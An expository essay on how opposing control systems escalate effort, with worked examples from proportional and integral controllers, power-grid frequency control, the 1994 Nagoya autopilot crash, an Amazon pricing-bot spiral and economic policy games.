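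The experiments bear only partly on conflict, because different outcomes can be compatible. Marken, who thought Bourbon's work more useful than any amount of debate about social standards, mentioned studies in which two people controlled the distance between lines on a screen. He concluded from them that people can get along only if the situation can vary in enough independent ways for everyone to control what matters to them. Two people who succeed at that aren't spending effort against each other, so a model that fits their movements well is little guide to how much effort a standoff takes.

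*Models and their worlds* (Bourbon and Powers, 1993) describes a demanding procedure for testing a model of one person following a target. Bourbon and Powers set the model's parameters while the target moved regularly, then left them unchanged when they made its movements irregular. The model correctly predicted how the person's behaviour would change. Fixing the parameters in advance tests a model better than adjusting it afterwards to match each new result.

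The same procedure would make a good test of conflict. A researcher could measure each person's gain alone, give the two people incompatible targets for a shared cursor, and predict the result without any further adjustment. For gains of 20 and 5 and targets at 10 and −10, the cursor should settle at about 5.8, with outputs of about 85 and −79. The outputs are the important part of the prediction because the cursor's position alone can't distinguish a standoff from an agreement to split the difference. Two equally matched people could leave the cursor in the middle either way, but they would hardly be pushing if they had agreed.

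People may also not behave like controllers with fixed gains. Marken pointed out that, unlike the controllers in the equations, each person in a conflict can see that the other is causing the trouble. Sullivan and colleagues, in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, examined whether such knowledge affects even very fast corrections. Pairs of people moved a shared cursor, each into their own target, and the cursor's position combined their hand positions. The researchers varied the widths of the targets so that a sideways error mattered to one person, both or neither, then made the cursor or a target jump and measured each person's involuntary response. They compared the responses with four game-theory models, which differed in whether a person represents the partner and whether the person gives weight to the partner's costs. The responses reflected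 a representation of the partner.

A reviewer of the paper by Sullivan and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that people may only have learned how far their own hand moves the cursor when someone else is also moving it. This is plausible because an opponent with a gain of 100 cuts the effect of a person's own output to 1/101 of what it would otherwise be. The person could learn that from the cursor alone, without any idea of a partner. Under either explanation, people adjust their corrections to the situation, which the two-controller model leaves out because its gains are fixed.

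Marken noticed something similar in his own cursor task, in which one mouse movement affected two goals. When the conflict became noticeable, the subject's gain seemed to change slightly and their behaviour began to differ systematically from the model's. He thought the subject might be reorganising their control, or that higher-level controllers might be intervening. With only one subject, this is just a hint that the model may fit people least well when a conflict is severe.

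People can also care about how they divide the effort. In Gillet (2012), two robotic handles jointly moved one cursor to a target, and either one person held both handles or two people held one each. The handles applied forces that made one direction hard for both hands and another easy for both, while each of the other two was hard for one hand and easy for the other. Pairs gave up some efficiency to divide the effort more fairly, but people working alone did not do this between their two hands. The pairs shared a target, so the experiment doesn't show what opponents would do. But the proportional rule responds only to error, so two controllers that follow it will each keep producing an effort of 1,000 at a standoff, whereas people who notice how much effort they are making may ease off or try to make the other side do so first.

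## Why effort can keep growing

Two proportional controllers with gains of 100 and reference values of 10 and −10 each level off at an effort of 1,000, because their errors settle at 10 and a fixed gain limits the effort for a given error. Other control rules set no such limit. An integral controller adds effort for as long as an error lasts, and people and organisms may come to respond more strongly to an error that won't go away.

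### How two correcting loops make a reinforcing one

Suppose controller 1's output rises by 1. This raises the shared variable, so controller 2 lowers its output. That brings the variable back down, so controller 1 raises its output further. Each controller is only correcting its own error, but together they turn an increase in controller 1's output into a further increase. Engineers call this positive feedback, and it does not necessarily make the outputs grow without limit.

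Whether it does depends on how much of the change comes back. If the controllers adjust in turn, controller 1 answers each extra unit of push from controller 2 with G1/(1 + G1) of a unit, because a proportional controller cancels only that fraction of a disturbance. Controller 2 answers with G2/(1 + G2). One full round therefore multiplies a change by

G1G2/((1 + G1)(1 + G2))

With gains of 1, the multiplier is 1/4, and an initial rise of 1 grows to 1.33. With gains of 100, the multiplier is about 0.98, and the same rise grows to about 51. The multiplier stays below 1 however high the fixed gains are, so each round adds less than the one before and the efforts settle.

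The multiplier would be exactly 1 if each controller cancelled all of the other's push. Starting from 0, controller 1 would bring the variable to 10 with an output of 10. Controller 2 would then need an output of −20 to bring it to −10. Controller 1 would then need 30, controller 2 would need −40, and so on without end. Integral action produces this endless growth because it cancels disturbances completely.

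### Integral action

When both controllers follow the integral rule, their outputs change at these rates:

rate of change of u1 = k1(r1 − v)

rate of change of u2 = k2(r2 − v)

The variable is still v = u1 + u2 + d. If d is constant, v changes at the sum of these two rates. The sum is positive when v is low and negative when v is high, so v moves to the value at which the sum is zero:

v = (k1r1 + k2r2)/(k1 + k2)

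This is the stalemate value. Controller 1's error there is k2(r1 − r2)/(k1 + k2), and multiplying it by k1 gives the rate at which controller 1's output grows:

k1k2(r1 − r2)/(k1 + k2)

Controller 2's output falls as fast as controller 1's rises, so v stays still while the two outputs move apart. If the reference values are 10 and −10 and k1 and k2 are both 1, v stays at 0 and each effort grows by 10 units a second, reaching 600 after a minute and 36,000 after an hour.

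This looks like excellent control to someone watching only v. The stalemate value does not depend on the disturbance d, so v returns to 0 after a constant disturbance, whereas two proportional controllers leave a small part of the disturbance uncorrected. A disturbance of 20 lowers each output by 10, and then the growth continues as before.

A smaller distance between the reference values slows the growth of the efforts but doesn't stop it. If the two values are 10 and 9.9, each effort grows by only 0.05 units a second, but after an hour it has grown by 180 units. The slower controller also limits how fast the efforts grow, much as the lower gain limits the effort in the proportional case. If k2 is 0.1 instead of 1, the rate falls from 10 to about 1.8 units a second.

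Effort keeps growing only if both controllers have integral action. If controller 2 is proportional with a gain of 100, controller 1 brings v to exactly 10 and stops there. The efforts are large, 2,010 for controller 1 against 2,000 for controller 2, but finite. Adding a proportional term to two integral controllers doesn't slow the growth, because the errors, and therefore the proportional terms, are constant at the stalemate value. Most industrial controllers combine the two terms, so if two of them have different reference values for one variable, only their output limits will stop the growth. At 10 units a second, effort reaches a limit of 500 in 50 seconds.

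### A shared goal, measured differently

In a power grid, even a small difference can be enough to keep effort growing. The generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, so once the grid has settled, the frequency is the same everywhere. It rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. Suppose several generators each have a controller that measures the frequency locally and uses integral action to bring it to 50 Hz. The controllers all have the same goal, but their sensors give slightly different readings.

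Dörfler and Grammatico (2016), in *Gather-and-broadcast frequency control in power systems*, proved that such a grid can't settle at a common frequency unless all the sensors have the same bias or only one controller uses integral action. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the grid does settle, with every generator at the same constant frequency f.
2. Write b for the bias of one controller's sensor, which then reads f + b. The controller changes its generator's output at a rate proportional to 50 − f − b, which is constant.
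3. If that rate were not zero, the generator's output would rise or fall for ever. The lines can carry only a limited amount of power away from it or towards it, so sooner or later the generator would speed up or slow down, and the frequency would not be constant after all. The rate must therefore be zero.
4. So f equals 50 − b, and this has to hold for every controller. A single frequency can't equal both 50 − b1 and 50 − b2 unless b1 and b2 are the same.

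Dörfler and Grammatico infer a rate of zero directly from the steady frequency. The limit on what the lines can carry justifies this step.

A sensor that reads 0.01 Hz too high makes its controller hold the true frequency at 49.99 Hz, and one that reads 0.01 Hz too low makes its controller hold it at 50.01 Hz. In the two-controller model, these are two different reference values, so the second generator keeps adding power and the first keeps cutting back, as if their operators had chosen different goals. The model has a single variable that stays constant while the efforts grow, but generators are separate machines joined by lines, and their frequencies diverge once the lines can no longer carry the difference in power. Dörfler and Grammatico write that the units "fight the physical dynamics".

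They simulated this on a 39-node model of the New England grid with random sensor biases, and the frequencies became unstable. *Distributed PI-Control with Applications to Power Systems Frequency Control* (Andreasson, Dimarogonas and colleagues, 2013) had already reported the same behaviour in a simulated 30-node network whose controllers combined proportional and integral terms. The integral terms never converged, so the frequencies diverged.

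Both results come from models, and grid operators have long avoided the arrangement that causes the problem. Andreasson and colleagues note that traditionally only one central controller in a transmission system uses integral action, while the generators use proportional control, known as droop. The problem matters most for designs that would give integral action to many small power sources that don't communicate with each other.

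Such designs are attractive because they work well in theory. Weitenberg, Jiang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems* that with perfect sensors the frequency returns to its proper value from any starting point. The guarantee no longer holds if the sensors have unequal biases, however small. Controllers need clocks to measure frequency, so clocks that drift slightly apart are enough to break the guarantee. A simulation with perfect sensors would not reveal the problem.

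Weitenberg and colleagues found that, even with perfect sensors, the final output of each generator depends on where it started. In the two-controller model, this dependence on the past can keep effort high after a conflict ends. Suppose controllers with reference values of 10 and −10 have opposed each other for a minute, reaching outputs of 600 and −600, and someone then changes both reference values to 0. The variable is already at 0, so both errors vanish and the outputs stay at 600 and −600. The controllers now have the same goal but continue to cancel each other indefinitely, because integral action changes the output only when there is an error. Proportional controllers would have dropped to zero effort at once.

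Weitenberg and colleagues propose a "leaky" integral controller, whose accumulated output drains away unless error keeps replenishing it. If the output drains at 1% a second and k is 1, the controller acts as a slow proportional controller with a gain of 100, settling at 100 units of effort per unit of error. Two of them with reference values of 10 and −10 would each stop at an effort of 1,000. In the grid, the leak makes a steady common frequency possible again, but the frequency no longer returns exactly to its proper value. Designers can make that error as small as they like by reducing the leak, but this also raises the effective gain, so the same disagreement between sensors wastes more effort.

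### When the gain itself rises

So far each controller has followed a fixed rule. If a controller's gain also rises while the error lasts, its effort grows at an increasing rate. The table compares three pairs of controllers, each with reference values of 10 and −10.

| Rule that both controllers follow | Effort of each after 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain of 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
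| Integral, k = 1 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Integral, k starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 a second | 2,400 | 186,000 |

In all three cases the variable stays at 0. If two proportional controllers raise their gains together, their efforts grow in proportion to the gains and stop growing when the gains do.

Perceptual control theory offers a reason why gain might rise. It expects people whose errors persist to change by trial and error, and those changes can include changes of gain. Suppose both gains are 100 and controller 1's rises to 200. Its error falls from 10 to 6.7, so a process that keeps whatever reduces error will keep the change. Controller 2's error rises to 13.3, which gives it more to correct. If its gain also rises to 200, both errors return to 10, and each effort has doubled to 2,000. Trial and error could also lead either side to give up its goal or find another way to reach it, so the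 theory allows gain to rise but doesn't require it.

*C-Escalation and D-Escalation*, by the sociologist Randall Collins, describes escalation between groups as a series of feedback loops. Fighting an outside enemy builds solidarity within a group, which leads to more fighting. Each side sees the other commit atrocities, which drives their beliefs further apart. Both look for allies, drive out neutrals and gather resources. These mechanisms fit the model fairly well. Solidarity and outrage raise a group's gain, making it respond more strongly to the same setback, and allies and resources raise its output limit.

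Collins gave no equations, and McClelland (2014) set out to supply some in *Cycles of Conflict*. He simulated conflict over time between agents that are perceptual controllers. He reports that the simulation accounts for many features of Collins's theory with fewer assumptions and reveals some dynamics that Collins's account lacks. This supports the idea that agents who only correct errors can produce an escalating conflict. But the simulation's match with Collins's theory is not evidence about how real groups behave, even though that theory rests on a lot of observation. To show that gain rises in real disputes, a researcher would have to measure how strongly each side reacts to setbacks of the same size early and late in the dispute.

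### Mother, fetus and blood sugar

Pregnancy is a biological case with the physical quantities that the social cases lack. David Haig's *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy* (1993) argues that natural selection favours fetal genes that draw more nutrients from the mother, and maternal genes that limit the transfer to what is best for her. One such conflict is over the mother's blood sugar. The placenta releases the hormone human placental lactogen into her blood. Haig proposed that it makes her body resist insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so that her blood sugar stays high for longer after a meal and the fetus can take up more of it. The mother's body responds by producing more insulin. If it can't produce enough, she develops gestational diabetes.

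Haig predicted "evolutionary escalation", in which selection favours stronger fetal action and then stronger maternal countermeasures. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2006) compares Haig's idea to a tug of war in which both sides pull hard while a flag tied to the rope barely moves.

Measurements of blood sugar and insulin fit part of this account. According to University of Louisiana at Monroe's *Mother-Fetus Competition*, the same meal raises both a woman's blood sugar and her insulin higher in late pregnancy than earlier, and both stay up for much longer. Opposed efforts would produce this pattern if the fetus were gaining somewhat. Haig asked why a mother who was only supplying her fetus would produce more insulin just as her body was becoming resistant to it. If she benefited from higher blood sugar, she could get it by producing less. According to University of Utah lecture notes on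 Haig's argument, the placenta also contains enzymes that break down insulin, which would weaken the mother's response further. The notes also state that her blood sugar falls in the first twelve weeks, when the fetus needs little, and holds steady later as its needs grow, so fetal consumption can't explain the fall.

The evidence for the rest is weaker. Placental lactogen and insulin resistance both rise as pregnancy advances, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. The explanation could also be cooperative if some tissues become more resistant than others, since the mother might then need extra insulin for some tissues while others leave more sugar for the fetus. Measurements within a pregnancy can show that two efforts oppose each other, but not that they have grown over thousands of generations.

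The mother's gain may not rise. If each unit of insulin does less, a controller with a fixed gain will let blood sugar go up, and the larger error will make it release more insulin. This matches the measurements, in which both blood sugar and insulin rise. The placenta may not be a controller, because Haig's argument works even if it releases its hormone without sensing the mother's blood sugar. In that case the mother's body is the only controller during a pregnancy, and the placenta is a disturbance that selection has strengthened. The rising gain in this example comes from evolution, which raises each side's output over generations without sensing anything or having a goal.

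### Do better controllers suffer worse conflicts?

In the 1973 passage that *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* quotes, Powers called one feature of conflict its worst: "the higher the quality of the control system, the more violent and disabling" the result. The claim sounds paradoxical, and if it were true of competence in general, training people to pursue their goals more effectively would make their conflicts worse. It follows from the model if four things hold:

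1. A better control system is one with higher gain.
2. The two efforts add, so that each can cancel the other.
3. The reference values stay fixed.
4. Neither side takes account of how the other will respond.

Gain is a natural measure of a controller's quality in Powers's framework. Powers and colleagues describe the loop with four linear equations, for sensing, comparing, acting and the effect of the action on the world. The loop's gain is the product of the constants around it, and the higher the gain, the less a disturbance moves the variable. By this measure, two controllers with gains of 100 are far better than two with gains of 1, and they exert a hundred times as much effort in a standoff. Integral action supports Powers even more strongly, because the same rule that removes a lone controller's error keeps effort growing in a conflict.

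But the quality of a controller depends on more than its gain. More accurate sensors also make a controller better, yet in the power grid they reduce the conflict, which would disappear if the sensors agreed exactly. Avoiding overshoot is another improvement, but it doesn't affect where two proportional controllers settle. Raising the gain can even make control worse, as it did when Åström and Murray simulated a process with a lag. Growth in effort also depends on both sides improving, because the lower gain limits the effort of both.

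Two people pushing on a door meet the requirement that their efforts add, as do a heater and a cooler in one room. The controllers in Skogestad's barn don't meet it, because only one drives the fan at a time, so neither wastes effort opposing the other, whatever their gains.

The reference values can change too. If the reference values for the controllers with gains of 100 changed from 10 and −10 to 1 and −1, each controller's effort would fall from 1,000 to 100. In Powers's hierarchy, a person's higher controllers could make this change, but they may also be causing the conflict.

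Foresight makes the largest difference. A controller that chooses its output to minimise its squared error plus one hundredth of its squared effort behaves, when working alone, exactly like a proportional controller with a gain of 100. For a reference value of 10, it chooses an output of 9.9. Suppose it now faces an opponent with a gain of 100 and a reference value of −10, and can predict how that opponent will respond. Each unit of its output will move the variable by only 1/101, so it stops at an output of about 19.5. The opponent stops at about −29, and the variable settles at −9.7, almost exactly the opponent's reference value. The total effort is about 49, instead of the 2,000 it would be without foresight, although both controllers still perform as well as before when they work alone.

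Powers's claim therefore holds for gain, provided that the efforts add and neither side changes its goal or anticipates the other. It doesn't hold for competence in general, which includes measuring accurately and knowing when more effort will achieve little. The claim fits simple machines much better than people, who have at least some ability to tell when more effort won't help much. In the experiment by Sullivan and colleagues, even people's fast, involuntary corrections reflected what a partner was doing.

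### Spirals in which nobody wants more

Escalation can start even when neither side has a goal that the other would reject. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) studied an example with six pairs of volunteers. Each person rested a finger under a lever that could press on it and record the force, and a motor started the exchange with a light press. The two then took turns pressing, and the forces escalated even though each person was trying to match the force they had just received.

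The researchers think the effort grows because people feel a force they produce as weaker than it is. According to UCL's press release (2003), people accurately perceive a force they receive, and the same weakening of self-produced sensations explains why they can't tickle themselves. Each person can therefore honestly report that the other pressed harder. Suppose each person's own push feels three quarters as strong as it is. To match a force of 1, one person has to press with 1.33. The other matches that with 1.78, and after eight turns the force is ten times what it was at the start.

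Both people in this experiment wanted the two forces to be equal, but each felt them as equal only when their own push was stronger than their partner's. The generators with biased sensors also shared a goal but measured the variable differently. In the experiment, the efforts grow by a constant factor instead of a constant amount, because each person responds to the ratio of the forces and not to their difference.

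Correcting the measurements would end this kind of spiral, but two people pushing a door in opposite directions could keep pushing even if they knew everything about each other. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024), a chapter in a handbook on the economics of conflict, analyses models in which one side misperceives what the other has done. In these models, the two sides eventually cooperate if the misperception is public, but they can become trapped in conflict if it is private. The volunteers' misperception was private because neither could feel what the other felt.

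In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs produced a similar spiral without any misperception. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) recounts that Amazon had used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen checked the prices every day and worked out the pattern, which The Register (2011) quotes. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

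A full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27. The corresponding multiplier in the exchange between two proportional controllers always stays below 1, but this one was above 1, so each round raised the prices by more than the one before. Ten rounds at this rate take a price of $2,198,177.95 to $23.7 million, its peak. From $35.54, the price of a used copy, the climb to that peak would take about eight weeks.

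Neither program had a goal for the price itself, so nothing held the price down. Each had a goal for the ratio between the two prices, and the programs were in conflict in the sense that profnath's price can't be both 99.83% and about 79% of bordeebook's. The ratio only moved between those two values, while the prices that the sellers used to control it grew more than tenfold in ten days. Posting a higher price also cost nothing, so the sellers had no growing effort to notice. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the climb ended at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed the price and lowered it.

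## What decides which side wins

*Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* describes two people pushing on a swinging door and notes that neither can win if they are matched in strength. A controller's strength combines at least four quantities: its gain, its output limit, its speed (how quickly it changes its effort) and its endurance (how long it can keep that effort up). A controller can be ahead of its opponent on one of these and behind on another, so each can win at different times.

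### One pair of controllers, several winners

Two proportional controllers again have reference values of 10 and −10, with no disturbance. Controller 1 has a gain of 1 and an output limit of 300, while controller 2 has a gain of 100 and an output limit of 100. The shared variable v settles at −9.7, almost exactly where controller 2 would hold it alone. The efforts are only about 20 and 29. Controller 1 could push fifteen times as hard, but its gain is too low to produce that much output here, so its higher limit makes no difference.

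If both controllers have integral action, with k1 at 1 and k2 at 10, controller 2 is faster and does better at first. v moves to the stalemate value of −8.2 and stays there while each effort grows by about 18 units a second. After about five seconds, controller 2 reaches its limit. Its output stays at −100, but controller 1's output keeps rising because v is still well below 10. v then rises too, comes within 0.2 of controller 1's goal five seconds later, and stops at 10, with controller 1's output at 110.

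The speeds affect only how long this takes. Once controller 2 is stuck at −100, v equals u1 − 100, and integral action keeps changing u1 until v is 10. Controller 1 wins, but its effort is 110, eleven times the 10 it would need alone, and 100 of those units only cancel controller 2.

Endurance can reverse the result again. Suppose that each controller runs on a battery holding 6,000 units, enough for an effort of 100 for one minute. While controller 1 is winning, it uses 110 units a second and controller 2 uses 100, so controller 1's battery runs out first, after about 58 seconds. With nothing opposing it, controller 2's output of −100 takes v to −100, far past its own goal, much as a person falls through a door when someone on the other side lets go. Controller 2 then eases off to −10 within about half a second, and its battery can hold v there for another 45 seconds or so. (This assumes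 protection against windup. Without it, controller 2 would keep pushing at full output and empty its battery in less than five seconds.)

| What decides | Rule and time | v | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Proportional, gains of 1 and 100 | −9.7 | Controller 2 |
| Speed | Integral, first five seconds | −8.2 | Controller 2 |
| Output limit | Integral, from about 10 to 58 seconds | 10 | Controller 1 |
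| Endurance | Integral, after 58 seconds | −10 | Controller 2 |

The controller with the higher output limit does not always win, even with integral action and unlimited batteries. Controller 1's limit has to exceed controller 2's by at least 10, the effort controller 1 would need alone. With limits of 105 and 100, both controllers saturate and v stops at 5. A steady disturbance changes the required margin. With a disturbance of −250 on v, controller 1 would need an output of 360 to hold v at 10, but its limit is 300. Controller 2 then wins with an effort of 60, although its limit is a third of controller 1's.

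### When both sides reach their limits

If both limits are 100, both controllers with integral action saturate. Their outputs cancel, so v equals the disturbance d as long as d is between −10 and 10. Neither controller can respond to a change in d, because controller 1 is already pushing up as hard as it can when v is below 10, and controller 2 is already pushing down as hard as it can when v is above −10.

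A larger disturbance gives one of them control again. If d is 15 and both outputs are at their limits, v would be 15, which is above even controller 1's goal of 10. Controller 1's error is now negative, so it reduces its output from 100 to 95, and v returns to 10. A controller at its limit can respond again when a disturbance pushes v past its goal, because it then needs less than its full output to hold v there.

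| Disturbance | u1 | u2 | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 100 | −95 | −10 |
| −6 | 100 | −100 | −6 |
| 3 | 100 | −100 | 3 |
| 15 | 95 | −100 | 10 |

A heater set to −10 and a cooler set to 10 would produce the same values of v, but they would use no effort while v is between those settings, whereas the saturated controllers use 200 units there with no net effect.

### The accident at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs a conflict between the crew and the autopilot over the angle of the aircraft's nose.

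Two surfaces at the tail of an A300 control that angle. The horizontal stabilizer is a small wing that can tilt as a whole, and the elevators are hinged flaps along its rear edge. In normal flight the two stay closely aligned. At Nagoya, the first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally moved a lever that starts a "go-around", in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its intended path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the go-around. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots (the commission couldn't establish which) engaged both autopilots, possibly hoping they would return the aircraft to its path. The autopilots began carrying out the go-around, while the first officer kept pushing his control wheel forward to get down to the runway.

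*Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains why the pilot and the autopilot could act at the same time. In most modes, pushing the control wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force disconnected the autopilot. In go-around mode, the pilot could override the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer however hard he pushed. The commission wrote that the design allowed "two control inputs for two different objectives" and gave no warning when this happened.

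The flight recorder shows how the two efforts grew:

| Seconds after the autopilots engaged | Elevators, degrees nose-down | Stabilizer, degrees nose-up | Angle of the nose above level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 13 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| 19 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| 39 | 9.9 | 12.3 | 8.6 |
| 53 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 21.5 |

For about ten seconds the first officer was winning. He reduced the thrust, which helped bring the nose down, and the aircraft began to descend. But the autopilot kept tilting the stabilizer for as long as the aircraft failed to climb, which is in effect integral action. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a degree of stabilizer movement has a much larger effect than a degree of elevator movement. The elevators could respond faster, but the stabilizer had more authority, the aviation term for how much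 a control can do at its limit. By the 19th second the stabilizer was close to its nose-up limit and the nose was rising again.

The first officer tried three times to move the stabilizer with its switch, but the switch doesn't work while an autopilot is engaged. After 31 seconds he disconnected the autopilots, which ended the conflict, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilot had left it. Two integral controllers likewise keep their opposed outputs after someone gives them the same goal.

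The crew had little chance of noticing that the autopilot was moving the stabilizer. In the early seconds, the aircraft flew level and then descended, as they intended, because the elevators were cancelling the stabilizer's effect. Indicators and wheels on the central pedestal showed the stabilizer's position, but they were outside the pilots' normal view and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had originally designed an audible warning for stabilizer movement during automatic flight. The British regulator asked for it to sound less often during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it from automatic flight altogether.

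The first officer's own effort was much easier to notice. He could feel the wheel resisting him and told the captain that he still couldn't push the nose down. The captain was not holding the controls and felt the resistance only when he took over, 45 seconds after the autopilots engaged. He pushed the wheel to its limit and the nose kept rising. A person in a conflict can usually feel how hard they are working, but they can't know from that alone what they are working against or how much more it can do.

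Engine thrust contributed to the crash along with unequal authority. Shortly before the captain took over, a safety function detected that the aircraft was close to stalling and increased the thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so extra thrust raises the nose. The captain then gave up on landing and applied full thrust, which raised it further. The nose reached about 52 degrees, and the aircraft lost speed, stalled and fell. The autopilot's side of the conflict won only in the sense that the nose went up, since the aircraft never achieved the steady climb at a safe speed that the autopilot's go-around called for.

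The commission listed twelve factors, including the position of the go-around lever, the crew's poor understanding of the autopilot, an unclear manual, weak coordination between the pilots, and the captain's delay in taking over. Another was that the aircraft lacked a modification that would have made a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. The commission thought this would have prevented the dangerous stabilizer position. Airbus had recommended the modification the year before but hadn't made it mandatory, and China Airlines was waiting to install it until its flight computers needed repair. The FAA describes the investigation as focused mainly on crew error, but several of the twelve factors concern the aircraft's design or the handling of this modification.

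Crews of similar Airbus aircraft had got into the same conflict in 1985, 1989 and 1991, and all three recovered. In 1985, the autopilot was holding 4,200 feet while the crew pushed the wheel forward to keep descending, until the stabilizer was fully nose-up and the elevators fully nose-down. In 1989, near Helsinki, the captain recovered by turning the manual wheel that moves the stabilizer, which is stronger than the elevators he had been using against it. At Nagoya, the captain used the stabilizer switch only in short bursts, and the commission concluded that he didn't know what position the stabilizer was in.

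### Counting instruments and targets

Economists instead work out who wins by counting instruments and targets. In the early 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out that to reach a set of fixed targets, a policymaker needs as many independent instruments as independent targets. *The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011) calls this the golden rule. A government that wants to choose both inflation and output needs two instruments, such as an interest rate and a level of public spending. If both instruments always move inflation and output in the same proportion, they count as one. The two movements of Marken's mouse also count as one when D is zero, so a person can't place the cursor freely.

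Tinbergen assumed that the economy doesn't react to the policymaker. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that people anticipate policy and change their behaviour. In the 1980s, economists began to treat policy as a game between players with their own goals. Acocella and colleagues applied Tinbergen's rule to these games.

Their results concern *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. If such a set exists, no player has a reason to depart from it alone. They reached two propositions about players who share a target variable but want different values for it:

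- If exactly one player meets the golden rule, the shared variable takes that player's value in any equilibrium, and the other players' policies have no effect on it.
- If two players meet the rule, no Nash equilibrium exists.

*Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability Under Rational Expectations* (Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella, 2008) proves both results for games with many variables and a public that anticipates future policy. *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets* (Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett, 2005) contains similar results for games in which players respond to events as they go.

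With one variable, the second proposition takes only a few lines to prove. Let v = u1 + u2 + d as before. Player 1 chooses u1 to minimize (v − r1)², and player 2 chooses u2 to minimize (v − r2)². Each has one instrument and one target, so both meet the rule.

1. Whatever player 2 does, player 1 can bring its loss to zero by choosing u1 = r1 − u2 − d. No other choice does as well, and this one makes v equal to r1.
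2. In the same way, player 2's only best choice makes v equal to r2.
3. In a Nash equilibrium both players would be making their best choices, so v would equal both r1 and r2. If r1 and r2 differ, that is impossible.

If the players took turns, their outputs would grow without end, like those of two controllers that each fully cancel the other's push. The proof shows only that no pair of outputs would satisfy both players, not that the outputs would grow.

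If the players agree on 10, there are many equilibria, whereas there are none if they disagree. Outputs of 10 and 0 are an equilibrium, and so are 610 and −600, because both pairs make v equal 10 and neither player can improve on that. Acocella and colleagues call this a coordination failure.

### What a cost on effort changes

Suppose that player 2 dislikes using its instrument and minimises (v − r2)² + c·u2², where c is the cost of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to u2 to zero gives

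u2 = (r2 − v)/c

This is the proportional rule with a gain of 1/c. Player 1 has no such penalty and still brings v to 10. If c is 1/100, player 2 settles at −2,000 and player 1 at 2,010. These are the same efforts as when an integral controller faces a proportional one with a gain of 100.

This is an example of the first proposition. If player 2's goal changes from −10 to −20, its output becomes −3,000, player 1's becomes 3,010, and v is still 10. Player 2's instrument works, since v would move if player 1 held its output fixed. The policy is ineffective because player 1 cancels it. Player 2's goal therefore changes how much output player 1 needs, but has no influence on where v ends up.

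When both players are penalized for effort, neither fully reaches its goal. Both behave like proportional controllers, and with c at 1/100 for each, v settles at 0 with efforts of 1,000. Under the golden rule, keeping one's own effort near zero counts as an extra target, so each player has one instrument for two targets. Neither meets the rule, so an equilibrium exists. This holds however small the penalty is, but a penalty a hundred times smaller makes each effort a hundred times larger.

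Limits on effort also restore an equilibrium. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues cite Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem that games of this kind have an equilibrium if each player's choices are bounded. If player 1's output is limited to 300 and player 2's to 100, outputs of 110 and −100 are an equilibrium, because player 1 has exactly the value it wants and player 2 would push harder but is already at its limit.

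The result that no equilibrium exists therefore assumes that effort is free and unlimited, which real effort seldom is. Acocella and colleagues rightly warn against adding costs to a model unless the player really bears them, because those costs change who wins and whether an equilibrium exists. But leaving out a small real cost is also a mistake, because the model then has no equilibrium when the real conflict has one with very high costs.

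### Why a narrow goal is an advantage

The golden rule compares the number of instruments a player has with the number of its targets, so a player can meet it by having fewer targets. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a central bank sets the interest rate and a government sets fiscal policy. The bank and the government want different values for inflation and output, and neither is penalized for using its instrument.

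| Central bank's targets | Government's targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and output | Inflation and output | Both influence inflation and output |
| Inflation | Inflation and output | Inflation is at the bank's value, and both influence output |
| Inflation | Output | Each gets the value it wants |
| Inflation | Inflation | No equilibrium |

In the second row, the bank and the government have one instrument each, but the bank determines inflation. Suppose the bank wants 2% inflation and the government wants 4%. The government has to weigh inflation against output and will accept some error in each. The bank accepts no error in inflation, whatever happens to output, so inflation is 2%. It stays at 2% even if the government raises its target to 6%.

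None of the four kinds of strength includes this advantage, though it resembles integral action, which also allows no lasting error. It depends on the bank caring about nothing else. If the bank also gives even a little weight to output, or wants to avoid large changes in interest rates, the government regains some influence over inflation. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues note that much of the research on independent, conservative central banks fits this row. They also suggest periods that fit the last row, such as Europe in the 1980s, when they say both authorities put inflation first. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, since prices and policies in those years did take some values.

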